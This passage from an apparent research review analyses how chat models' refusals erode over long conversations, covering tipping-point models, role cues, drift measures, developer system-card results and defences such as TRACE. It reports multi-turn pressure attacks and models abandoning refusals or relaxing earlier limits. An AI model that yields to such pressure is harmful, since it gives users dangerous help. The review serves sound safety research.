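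The 2025 paper checked its formula only against toy vectors like these. The 2026 tests used six trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the activations for six good phrases to get B and for six bad phrases to get D. They excluded two cases close to the boundary, and the formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the remaining 16.

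With those two included, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A method with that 72% accuracy would get at least 16 right by chance about 9% of the time. The 18 cases also came from giving three prompts to six similar models, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent tests would. Most of them tipped immediately, so they provide little evidence about whether the formula can predict when a delayed change will happen.

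The researchers detect a tip at the token level by comparing dot products with the same B and D vectors that the formula uses, so this test is not independent of the prediction. They therefore also had an AI judge label 704 generated sentences. The two methods agreed on whether bad output appeared in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. A sentence denying that the Earth is flat uses much the same words as one asserting it.

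In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the account to networks with many layers and described the single-head version as massively over-simplified. They redefined tipping as the first time an internal measure crosses the boundary between good and bad output. Their rule was right about whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases across seven models, including the much larger Pythia-12B.

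These tests are only distant evidence about chat models that stop refusing. None of the models tested was a chat model trained to refuse, "bad" output included false, irrelevant and repetitive text, and the main tests followed the continuation of one prompt rather than a conversation of many turns. Johnson and Huo say that alignment training could move B and D far enough apart that the second inequality never holds for a given topic, though they expect some new topic or prompt to make it hold again. They also cite another organisation's study in which GPT-4o gave harmful replies, but they could not calculate GPT-4o's tipping point because they didn't have its activations.

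The second inequality also conflicts with some of the evidence on refusals. If B stands for refusing and D for complying, the account requires earlier refusals to make compliance more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that inserting refusals made compliance less likely, and the experiments with forged refusals had the same result. Jordan found the opposite on four models, but for requests for opinions and not for the safety requests. On present evidence, refusals seem to be on the stable side of the inequality, where B keeps reinforcing itself. The user's messages could still lead the model to comply, but that would be a different process from earlier refusals gradually making compliance more likely.

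### Sharp breaks in 26 dialogues

*From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory post by a student, reports abrupt changes in a trained chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, over 26 dialogues of up to 50 turns. In 14 of them, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't". The other 12 were attempts to make it break its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the author classed 20 of those breaks as sharp, most often around turn 10.

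The author recorded activations only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which are too far apart to show that the change inside the model was sudden. In the log-odds example, readings at turns 5 and 10 would show compliance probabilities of 27% and 98%, followed by almost no change. The change would look sudden even though the log-odds rose by the same amount every turn.

Every safety dialogue broke, and the five dialogues that held were all about contractions, so the experiment can't compare safety dialogues that broke with ones that held. The post reports that activations from two layers predicted which dialogues would break with 85.7% accuracy, and readings at turn 5 with 71.4%. If these figures refer to the 14 contraction dialogues, they amount to 12 and 10 correct predictions. Predicting a break every time would have been right for the nine that broke. The author also picked the two best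 layers out of 80, which makes some success likely by chance.

Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down, which makes their fluctuations grow. The post found no rise in variance before the breaks, but a dialogue that broke around turn 10 had only one or two earlier readings. That is too few to tell whether fluctuations were growing, so the null result isn't evidence for or against a tipping point.

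Variance can rise in conversations between people. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, compared 652 Wikipedia discussions, some of which turned hostile and some of which did not. In the hostile ones, several measures of how the participants' language differed became more variable before the discussion derailed. The effects were small, between 0.20 and 0.36 standard deviations, and a second set of 1,169 discussions gave mixed results. A study would need about 120 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the largest of these effects.

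Variance can rise clearly even when a model is not near a tipping point. In the log-odds example, the variance of a single yes/no reply is p × (1 − p), which grows from 0.05 at turn 3 to 0.25 at turn 6 only because the probability approaches 50%. A better test would look for slower recovery by adding one harmless, distracting message at different points in the conversation and counting how many turns the internal measure takes to return to its previous course.

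### Abrupt shifts tied to role cues

Li, Zhang and colleagues also describe abrupt changes and connect them to role cues, which are words that assign a character to someone in the conversation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found sharp peaks at names introduced with a role, where the activations carried the most information about whether the model would eventually comply. They conclude that a name can switch the model from following its policy to staying consistent with the role.

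A peak at a particular word shows where the information is, but not how quickly the model changed. A name that appears only in some kinds of conversation could predict the outcome without causing it. The cue is also an abrupt change to the text, so even a model that responds smoothly to evidence could respond abruptly to it. In the belief-dynamics formula, a cue that raised the starting log-odds from −6 to −1 would immediately increase the probability of compliance from 0.2% to 27%.

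The same paper plots the activations in two dimensions and finds one large movement out of the refusal region followed by small steps. The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps similar points together but distorts longer distances, so the length of a step in the plot doesn't reliably show its size. The projections on the refusal direction support this description better, since nearly all of their fall came at the first turn. But that turn also reworded the request, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the role cue.

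In one ablation, removing role cues lowered the failure rate by 17.8 percentage points, from about 94% to around 76%. This puts a rough limit on how much role cues matter, since most failures in that experiment did not require them, though the cues may still affect when failures happen.

To isolate the effect of the cue, a researcher could keep the final request fixed and move the cue to an earlier or later turn. If the cue causes the jump, the jump should move with it. The researcher could also put a neutral name of the same length at the same point to test whether any new name produces a similar jump.

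### Drift that levels off

Not all drift continues until the model fails. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Writing D(t) for this divergence at turn t, they propose

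D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − effect of any reminder

The function g describes the usual change at a given level of drift. If it is positive when drift is low and negative when drift is high, D moves toward an equilibrium D*, where the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t), which gives D* = −a / b

For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4.

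That estimate comes from an eight-turn task in which models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that conflicted with them. A second set of tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks. In both, divergence fluctuated within a limited range instead of growing without limit. Reminding models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence on τ-bench by 6–12%.

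The fitted lines are weaker evidence for a restoring force than they appear. If D were just random noise around a fixed average, with no restoring force, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope b would be about −1. The fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B, with and without reminders, ranged from −0.96 to −1.25, so several are close to what pure noise would produce. These results are still consistent with the claim that drift doesn't accumulate, but they don't show that a restoring force exists.

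The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b = −2.44, contradicts the equilibrium account if taken literally. Each deviation from D* would be multiplied by −1.44 at the next turn, so deviations would alternate in sign and grow without limit. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes from one turn to the next, so the estimate is probably just imprecise. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B also rose from 14.8 to 15.7 rather than falling.

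Dongre and colleagues did not study refusals, and left safety-critical settings to future work. Their measure could also miss erosion, because the divergence between GPT-4.1 and the tested model might not change if both became less likely to refuse as the conversation grew. In a study of refusals, it would be better to compare each reply with the same model's reply to the request without the preceding conversation.

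Compliance can level off at a rate that is unsafe. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −6 and close 30% of the remaining distance to −2 at each turn. The probability of compliance is 3% at turn 3, 8% at turn 6 and 10% at turn 9, then levels off at 12%. The model would then grant about one request in eight for the rest of the conversation. If the log-odds levelled off at 2 instead, it would grant nearly nine in ten.

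In Salmani and Lewis's results, the safe-response rate fell much faster over the first six replies than over the next 45. This looks somewhat like levelling off, but the figures are averages across conversations. The average would slow in the same way if fragile conversations failed early and the rest failed later, even if no conversation reached an equilibrium.

### Data that would separate the accounts

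These accounts describe different things, and more than one could be true of the same model. But they lead to different expectations for a single conversation in which the user keeps pursuing the same prohibited request.

| Account | Expected course of one conversation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief dynamics (Bigelow and colleagues) | Log-odds of compliance rise smoothly as consistent evidence accumulates, so the probability follows an S-curve | Log-odds jump although no turn adds unusually strong evidence |
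| Competition for attention (Johnson and Huo) | Good replies gradually weaken the balance in favour of refusing, and the reply changes when the balance crosses zero | Earlier refusals make later refusals more likely |
| Sharp break (*From Drift to Snap*) | Replies and activations hold steady, then both change within a turn or two | Readings at every turn show several intermediate values |
| Role cues (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | Refusal drops at the turn that contains the cue | The drop stays at the same turn when the cue moves |
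| Equilibrium (Dongre and colleagues) | Refusal weakens at first, then fluctuates around a stable level | Refusal keeps weakening in much longer conversations |

The most useful data would be about 100 replies to the fixed request at every turn of the same conversation, drawn from copies of the conversation that the researcher then discards. This gives each conversation its own curve, which avoids the averaging error. At 50% compliance, 100 replies have a standard error of 5 points. That is small enough to distinguish a rise of 1 in the log-odds per turn, which changes the probability of compliance by at most 24 points in one turn, from a rise of 3, which can change it by more than 60.

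Grading the replies would also help, because a label of "refused" or "complied" hides partial answers. *SPINE* (2026), a test of sycophancy (giving in to a user's pressure), scores how strongly a model maintains its position at each of up to 25 turns. Scores range from 4 down to 0 (collapse), and the values in between mark partial concessions. A gradual failure might score 4, 3, 1, 0 and an abrupt one 4, 4, 0. Both add up to 8, so they would also get the same result on the summary measure in *SPINE*, which divides the total by the maximum possible. Researchers should publish the score at every turn so that readers can distinguish the two.

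The researcher should also record activations at every turn and from several layers. If the projection falls steadily while the compliance probability follows an S-curve, a threshold is the simplest explanation. If both jump at the same turn, they should first check whether the user's message changed at that turn. Repeating the experiment with messages that apply similar pressure throughout would show whether the jump needs an abrupt cue.

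A researcher could also reverse the pressure by adding turns that favour refusal after the model has started to comply, and count how many it takes to restore the original refusal rate. Under the belief-dynamics formula, an equal amount of evidence for refusal should roughly undo the change. Under the attention account, bad output can reinforce itself once it appears, so the model might keep complying after the original pressure has gone.

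The beginning of the curve is the hardest part to measure, and it is also where a warning would be most useful. In the log-odds example, compliance rises from 0.7% to 1.8% between the first and second turns, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,500 replies at each turn. With an open model, it is more efficient to read the probability of common refusal openings directly from the network, as Bigelow and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". The researcher would have to check those probabilities against complete replies, since a reply can open with an apology and still grant the request.

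## Finding out how general the drift is

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations in which someone set out to make a model fail. How general the drift is depends on whether it also happens in ordinary conversations, in other models, and in other architectures (designs of the network and ways of producing text). The answer can differ across these three cases. For example, every chat model might drift because developers train them in similar ways, even if nothing in the architecture requires it.

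### Ordinary conversations

The best evidence on conversations without a harmful aim comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They recorded each model's activations while it answered 240 questions in the role of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and again while it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the averages:

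Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation across the characters)

The higher a reply's projection on this axis, the more it resembles the model's usual assistant character rather than some other character. The axis lies close to the main dimension along which the characters differ. The characters' positions along that dimension are similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, so it makes sense to compare the models.

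GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each held 100 conversations with each tested model on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the projection drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. It ended much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

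So drift on this axis doesn't require a user who is trying to cause harm, though some users did pressure the model. Before one reply with a low projection, the user accused the model of hedging and putting on a routine, and before others, users demanded to know what the model experiences. Replies also tended to have low projections when users disclosed emotional distress or asked for a particular literary voice, and high projections when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits.

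The curves could fall for reasons other than drift. Each point averages only the conversations that lasted that long, sometimes as few as ten, so the average could fall because shorter conversations have dropped out. The readings also come from the words of the reply, and a reply about grief may have a lower projection than one about code simply because of its subject and tone.

A bigger limitation for studying erosion is that the conversations contained no fixed harmful request, so the curves don't show whether refusals weakened. Lu and colleagues tested harmful requests separately, in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they told the model to play one of the 275 characters and asked it an unrelated question. In the second, they asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The lower the projection of the first reply, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39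 to 0.52 depending on the model.

Position on the axis accounts for 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies (the square of the correlation). Part of that 15–27% probably comes from the instruction itself, which was still in the dialogue history when the harmful question arrived. Qwen3-32B was about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel and when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon. A model that has drifted over 15 turns of philosophy has no such instruction in its history, so the correlation might be quite different in that case.

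Some of the evidence is causal. When the researchers assigned models harmful characters to provoke failures, the models gave harmful replies 65–89% of the time, and pushing activations toward the assistant end lowered that rate significantly. But the models then mostly redirected the conversation toward a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some of them. This fits Zhong and Li's finding that the axis is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Drift along the Assistant Axis is best treated as a risk factor for harmful replies, and a study of erosion still has to measure refusals directly.

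### Whether the drift accumulates

If drift accumulates, each turn moves the model a little further from where it was. Lu and colleagues tested this on about 15,000 user messages per model. They used an embedding of each message to predict the projection of the model's next reply and the change in projection since its previous reply. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains.

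The latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position but only about 10% of the variation in how much that position changed. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the earlier position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation. If they are right, the position should stay low while a user talks about grief for ten turns and recover when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

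The numbers are consistent with that. Suppose only the latest message matters and it explains 65% of the variation in position. Consecutive messages tend to be similar, so position often changes little from one reply to the next, and much of that change is noise. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message explains about 10% of the change.

Steady accumulation can also give almost the same numbers. Suppose half the conversations are about coding and never drift, while the other half are about emotions and fall by 1 unit at every turn for 15 turns. Each reading also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the embedding identifies only the conversation's subject, it explains 61% of the variation in position, because the emotional conversations are much lower on average. It explains only 11% of the variation in the change from one turn to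 the next, because a 1-unit step is small compared with the noise in two readings.

The result is therefore evidence against one simple kind of accumulation, in which the content of each message determines a distinct and lasting step, because the message would then predict the change well. It doesn't rule out a slow, steady drift hidden by noise.

The researchers could also repeat the regression within each subject and add the previous projection as a second predictor. If the previous projection still helped predict the next one after accounting for the latest message, that would suggest the earlier conversation has its own effect. A cleaner test would end every conversation with the same message. If only the latest message matters, the projection should be the same after 15 turns about grief as after 15 turns about code.

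### What developers report

In August 2025, OpenAI gave an example of how its safeguards can weaken. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". OpenAI based the test conversations on real situations and chose ones that were likely to cause failures. In conversations that asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, an October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, and its safety held up better as the conversation grew. This is direct evidence that a developer can reduce erosion between two versions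 of a model. The result would be more informative if the report gave the number of turns and the rate at the first turn.

The improvements of 50% and 16% that OpenAI reported in May 2026 are harder to interpret, because the company gave no starting rates. If 50% means a relative rise in safe replies, the earlier rate was at most 67%. If it means that failures halved, the rate of safe replies could have gone from 95% to 97.5%. The tests also measured whether the model noticed that earlier messages made a later request more dangerous. A model can improve at that without becoming more consistent when a user repeats a request that was plainly prohibited from the start.

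OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, includes tests in which an automated adversary adapts to the model's replies over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models, even though the adversaries were quite different from those used in its training. The score depends on the number of attempts allowed, because the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This score helps estimate how much effort a determined person would need, but it doesn't distinguish a model that weakens over a conversation from one with a small constant chance of failure.

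Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports both single-turn and multi-turn results. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user with a set persona, aim and tactics. These are the results for two areas, through the developer interface with no system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and on the company's own site, claude.ai:

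| Test | What the score counts | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single requests | Harmless replies | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | Conversations appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | Harmless replies | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | Conversations appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

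The drop from 99.30% to 60% does not show erosion, because a conversation counts as a failure if the model behaves inappropriately at any point. Even a constant 5% chance of failure per turn would give a score of about 60% over ten turns (0.95^10). The two tests also use different messages and different grading rules.

The written observations in the same card are more direct evidence of erosion, and stronger evidence than a gap between two incompatible scores. Anthropic's reviewers found that the company's own recent model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" within a conversation, and sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. They add that these patterns were not pervasive, and that the model still declined the most dangerous steps even where it went further than they would have liked.

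The system prompt on claude.ai raised the multi-turn score for suicide and self-harm by 34 points. A finding about a model therefore applies to the configuration researchers tested and may not carry over to the same model in a different product. Both companies also ran these tests without some of the protections they use in their products, such as separate classifiers that monitor conversations.

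### Which models have evidence of which kind

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) compared many models on one test. It measured how often a tool-using AI agent that first refused a dangerous request later carried it out under continued pressure. This rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. It was 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

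The rate leaves out tasks the agent never refused, so it should appear beside the initial refusal rate. Opus 4.6 first refused in 76% of the adversarial tasks and later gave in on 8% of those, so it kept refusing in about 70 of every 100 tasks. GPT-4o first refused in 57% and gave in on more than a quarter of those, so it kept refusing in fewer than 43. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests might rarely give in later because those refusals are its firmest.

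The rate is cumulative, like the scores in the system cards. *BLINDSPOT* therefore shows that a first refusal is much less reliable in some models than in others, but it does not show that the risk grows as the conversation continues.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) likewise concludes that a firm refusal at the first turn is a poor guide to safety over a conversation. When users clarified their intent, conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not the first reply had been safe. But the paper's regression found that first-turn safety did predict safety over the conversation, so "poor guide" may be too strong. Some of the change could also be legitimate, since users who clarify their intent may add a relevant fact.

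This table shows which model families have evidence about behaviour over a conversation and which have internal readings. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far took such a reading.

| Family | Behaviour over a conversation | Internal measure over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3B: safe replies became rarer (Salmani and Lewis). 8B: researchers provoked failures over several turns (Li, Zhang and colleagues). 70B: 10% or less of first refusals later failed (*BLINDSPOT*) | 8B: refusal projection fell, mostly at the first turn (Li, Zhang and colleagues). 70B: Assistant Axis projection fell on some subjects (Lu and colleagues) |
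| Gemma | 26B: safe replies became rarer (Salmani and Lewis) | 27B, version 2: Assistant Axis projection fell on some subjects (Lu and colleagues). 27B, version 3: factuality direction reversed (Lampinen and colleagues) |
| Qwen | 7B and 72B: uneven effects of irrelevant text, without a real conversation (*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*) | 32B: Assistant Axis projection fell on some subjects (Lu and colleagues) |
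| GPT-OSS | 20B: safe replies became rarer (Salmani and Lewis) | – |
| GPT (closed) | 10% or less of first refusals later failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 25% for GPT-4o (*BLINDSPOT*) | – |
| Claude | 8% of first refusals later failed for Opus 4.6, 47% for Haiku 4.5 (*BLINDSPOT*). Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed earlier limits (Anthropic) | – |
| Gemini and Grok | By the second turn, 92% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% with Grok 4.3 had an unsafe reply (*TAF-MED*) | – |
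| Mistral | 60% of first refusals later failed for Large 3 (*BLINDSPOT*) | – |

The behavioural evidence covers models from many developers, but the studies measure different things under different kinds of pressure. The internal evidence comes from open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models. The strongest current models have therefore been studied only through their behaviour, if at all, and a drift found in Llama-3-8B may not occur in them.

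Few models have both kinds of evidence from the same conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues provide both for Llama-3-8B, but only for conversations designed to provoke failures. Llama-3.3-70B has both, but from different conversations. It moved away from its assistant character in emotional and philosophical conversations, yet it rarely abandoned a first refusal in *BLINDSPOT*. These results are compatible because the first concerns character and the second concerns refusals by an agent with tools. They show why internal drift on one subject is a poor basis for predicting lost refusals on another.

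Size doesn't explain the differences between models. The safe-response rate fell in all three of Salmani and Lewis's models, which range from 3 to 26 billion parameters. In *BLINDSPOT*, Mistral Large 3 did far worse than the smaller Llama-3.3-70B. Training is a more likely explanation, but the studies compare finished models that differ in size, data and safety training at once.

### Reasoning models

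A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before each reply. This might protect against erosion, because the model can consider its policy again each turn. It might also make erosion worse, if the model reasons from the earlier conversation to an excuse for complying.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested how much the reasoning affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain, and scored how fully each reply complied. Fixing the chain greatly reduced the variation in scores in all four models, and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Had the level of compliance been settled before the reasoning began, replies from the same chain would have varied as much as replies from different chains.

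They then took 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. In a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome. One opening sentence could lead to compliance in almost all of 15 samples, while another with nearly the same meaning led to refusal in all 15. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

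*Beyond a Single Direction* separated the effects of the reasoning and the activations in the same small Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, it complied with 39% of the requests. With the same push, it complied with 70% when they removed the reasoning and 94% when it wrote new reasoning. The original reasoning had evidently preserved many of the refusals. When the researchers stopped the push but kept the new reasoning, the model still complied with 48%.

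These experiments used single requests, so they can't show what happens to the reasoning as a conversation grows. But they suggest one way refusals could weaken. If earlier turns make one opening sentence slightly less likely and another slightly more likely, the refusal rate can fall even though each chain of thought still leads to the same outcome.

An investigator could test this by generating several chains at each turn and several replies from each chain. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 90% at the first turn to 60% at the tenth. If each chain still leads almost always to refusal or almost always to compliance, the rate fell because the model now writes more chains that lead to compliance. If replies from the same chain have become more mixed, the reasoning now determines the reply less. A single projection onto the refusal direction would not distinguish these cases. The direction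 is also a weaker tool in these models, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing it suppressed refusal less reliably than in other chat models and usually made the models 5–30% worse at ordinary reasoning tasks.

Written reasoning doesn't prevent erosion altogether. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason explicitly about safety policies, yet its safe-response rate fell about as far as those of the other two models in Salmani and Lewis's study. Claude Fable 5.1 always reasons before it replies, but it sometimes relaxed limits it had set earlier. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without reasoning to find out whether reasoning slows erosion.

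### What follows from autoregression

By definition, a chat model conditions each token on all the earlier text, but it doesn't follow that the conversation's influence builds up until it overwhelms the safety training. Some explanations of erosion make this inference, which makes erosion sound inevitable.

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a text into a product:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

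The formula can express any probability distribution over texts, including one in which the assistant always refuses harmful requests, however long the conversation. It allows the history to affect the next reply but doesn't determine the size or direction of the effect.

Suppose the log-odds of refusing start at 2.2, which is a 90% chance, and change by c with each turn. If c is −0.2, the chance of refusing after ten turns is 55%. If c is 0, it stays at 90%, and if c is 0.2, it rises to 98.5%. An autoregressive model could have any of these values of c, and the difference comes from training.

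Real models can become more cautious over a conversation as well as less. A harmless question made all nine of Jordan's models less willing to give a negative opinion, and in several experiments, inserting refusals made models less likely to comply later. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to that model and Claude Mythos 5.2, which, judging by the name, is the opposite of erosion. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to become more careful as signs of danger accumulate.

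Autoregression helps explain why a failure might persist, since one unlucky compliant reply stays in the history and can make another more likely. But an unexpected refusal stays there too, so this feedback can amplify a change in either direction.

Erosion requires that a model's reply depend on the conversation history, as it does in any model that can hold a coherent conversation. A model that wrote its whole reply at once, instead of token by token, could therefore still respond differently after a long conversation if it received that conversation as input.

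### Base models and other architectures

Base models have almost no refusals to lose, but their internal measures could still drift. Lu and colleagues found signs that the Assistant Axis exists before chat training. When the base version of Gemma-2-27B read texts that the chat version had written in character, the main dimensions of variation in its activations were nearly identical to the chat version's. Adding the axis to the activations of base Gemma and Llama models made them more likely to continue a text in the voice of a helpful professional, such as a therapist or consultant.

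In those experiments, the researchers changed the base models' activations directly but did not test the models for drift over a conversation. They could easily do so by having a base model read a finished conversation between a user and a chat model, and recording its projection at the end of every reply. If the projection falls as much as it does in the chat model, the drift probably reflects the changing text, which any model trained on human writing would represent in some way. If it falls only in the chat model, the chat training must contribute.

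All the open models in the table are transformers, which use attention to draw on individual earlier tokens. A state-space model instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory that it updates with each new token, so details from early in a long conversation may fade. This could weaken the effect of an early attempt to manipulate the model, but also the effect of a system prompt or an early refusal. The architecture alone gives no reason to expect more or less drift overall.

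Diffusion language models start with a reply whose tokens are hidden or scrambled and refine many of them together over several passes. Later words can therefore influence earlier ones, so the opening phrase may have less control over the rest of the reply than it does in an autoregressive model. Earlier turns still influence the reply in much the same way, because the finished conversation is part of the input. The opening of a harmful answer might therefore be less likely to make a diffusion model continue it, but the model might still become less likely to refuse over 20 turns.

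These predictions are based on how the models work, and results from transformers can't confirm them. They are also why "autoregressive drift" is a poor name for the phenomenon until someone has compared it with drift in a model that generates text differently.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether architecture matters, researchers would need to train a transformer, a state-space model and a diffusion model of similar size on the same text, because existing models differ in size, data and safety training as well as architecture. They would then fine-tune two copies of each, one on safety examples that contain a single request and one on examples that span many turns. This would produce six fine-tuned models to compare with the three base models.

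All of them should read the same conversations, in three kinds of equal length:

- harmless work on code or documents
- harmless conversations about emotions or the nature of AI
- conversations in which a user keeps pursuing a prohibited aim

At turns 1, 5, 10 and 20, the researchers would make requests from a fixed set in separate copies of each conversation. The set should include harmless requests, to detect models that have become too cautious or too confused to help. Every model would first be tested on the same transcripts. In a second run, each model would write its own earlier replies, to show how much its own mistakes add to the drift.

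The set should contain about 100 different requests. If the effect of the history varies between requests with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 100 requests give a standard error of 2.5 points for one model and about 3.5 for the difference between two. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 7 points or more between architectures.

For the internal readings, the researchers would fit a refusal direction separately for each model, refit it at each later turn, and rescale the projections to make them comparable across models. The marker that closes the user's message is a convenient place to take the reading, since all three architectures process it before they finish a reply. In the diffusion model, the reading may change as the reply takes shape, so the researchers should take it on the first pass. The base models rarely refuse, so the researchers would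 need another measure for them, such as the Assistant Axis.

If refusals weakened in all three architectures after single-request training and held after multi-turn training, the training data would be the main cause. If they weakened in the transformer under both kinds of training and held in the other two, the architecture would be the better explanation. Conversation length would matter little on its own if refusals weakened only when the user pursued a prohibited aim. If the Assistant Axis projection fell in the emotional conversations while the refusal rate stayed the same, the two kinds of drift would be separate problems.

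Training new models is expensive, but several parts of the experiment need only existing ones. Researchers can feed the same transcripts to a base model and its chat version, or run a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off where the developer allows it. Developers could also insert a fixed set of requests at several turns of the multi-turn tests they already run, and publish the refusal rate at each of those turns.

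## Detecting and limiting the erosion

A developer can test the model in conversations before release, train it on whole conversations, monitor it in use, or change its activations or input while it runs. Each of these methods needs to be evaluated on both how often the model grants requests it should refuse and how often it refuses requests it should grant, which is called over-refusal. If only the first were measured, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tested 15 models that handle both images and text and found that they tended either to miss risks that built up gradually or to refuse harmless conversations.

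### Testing conversations before release

Anthropic grades each conversation in its multi-turn tests by rules specific to the type of risk. The test for influence operations, for example, uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and partial help counts as a failure. In these tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

Small samples limit what such tests can detect. On suicide and self-harm, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% (± 14) without a system prompt, and its predecessor scored 54% (± 14). If these are 95% margins, each score comes from roughly 50 conversations, and the margin on the difference is about 20 points. A new version could therefore be considerably worse without the test detecting it. Narrowing each margin to 5 points would take about 370 conversations per model.

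Tests also miss failures nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures involved an agent's actions rather than lost refusals in chat, but chat tests could have similar gaps.

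### Training on whole conversations

TRACE, which Miah and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three kinds of conversation:

- 4,000 adversarial conversations, in which other models tried to provoke failures
- 2,400 harmless conversations on topics that aren't sensitive
- 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, which build up over as many as three turns to a request the model should answer

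A conversation of T turns gives T training examples, each ending at a different user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every example with signs of manipulation, scores for an innocent and a hostile reading, and an overall risk from 1 to 5. The model being trained should answer fully at a risk of 1 or 2, answer within limits at 3, and refuse at 4 or 5. Because each turn has its own target, the model can still be trained to answer the early turns of an adversarial conversation. When the target was refusal, the researchers replaced the original reply with a safe one.

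The model learned first from these examples and then through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it received the same penalty for refusing a request it should answer fully as for giving a harmful answer to that request.

Miah and colleagues tested the result on 120 harmful aims with seven ways of provoking failures over several turns. They tested over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts.

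| Defence | Harmful aims achieved | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Filter that tracks the conversation's embedding (NBF) | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| Safety reasoning trained on single prompts (STAIR) | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
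| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

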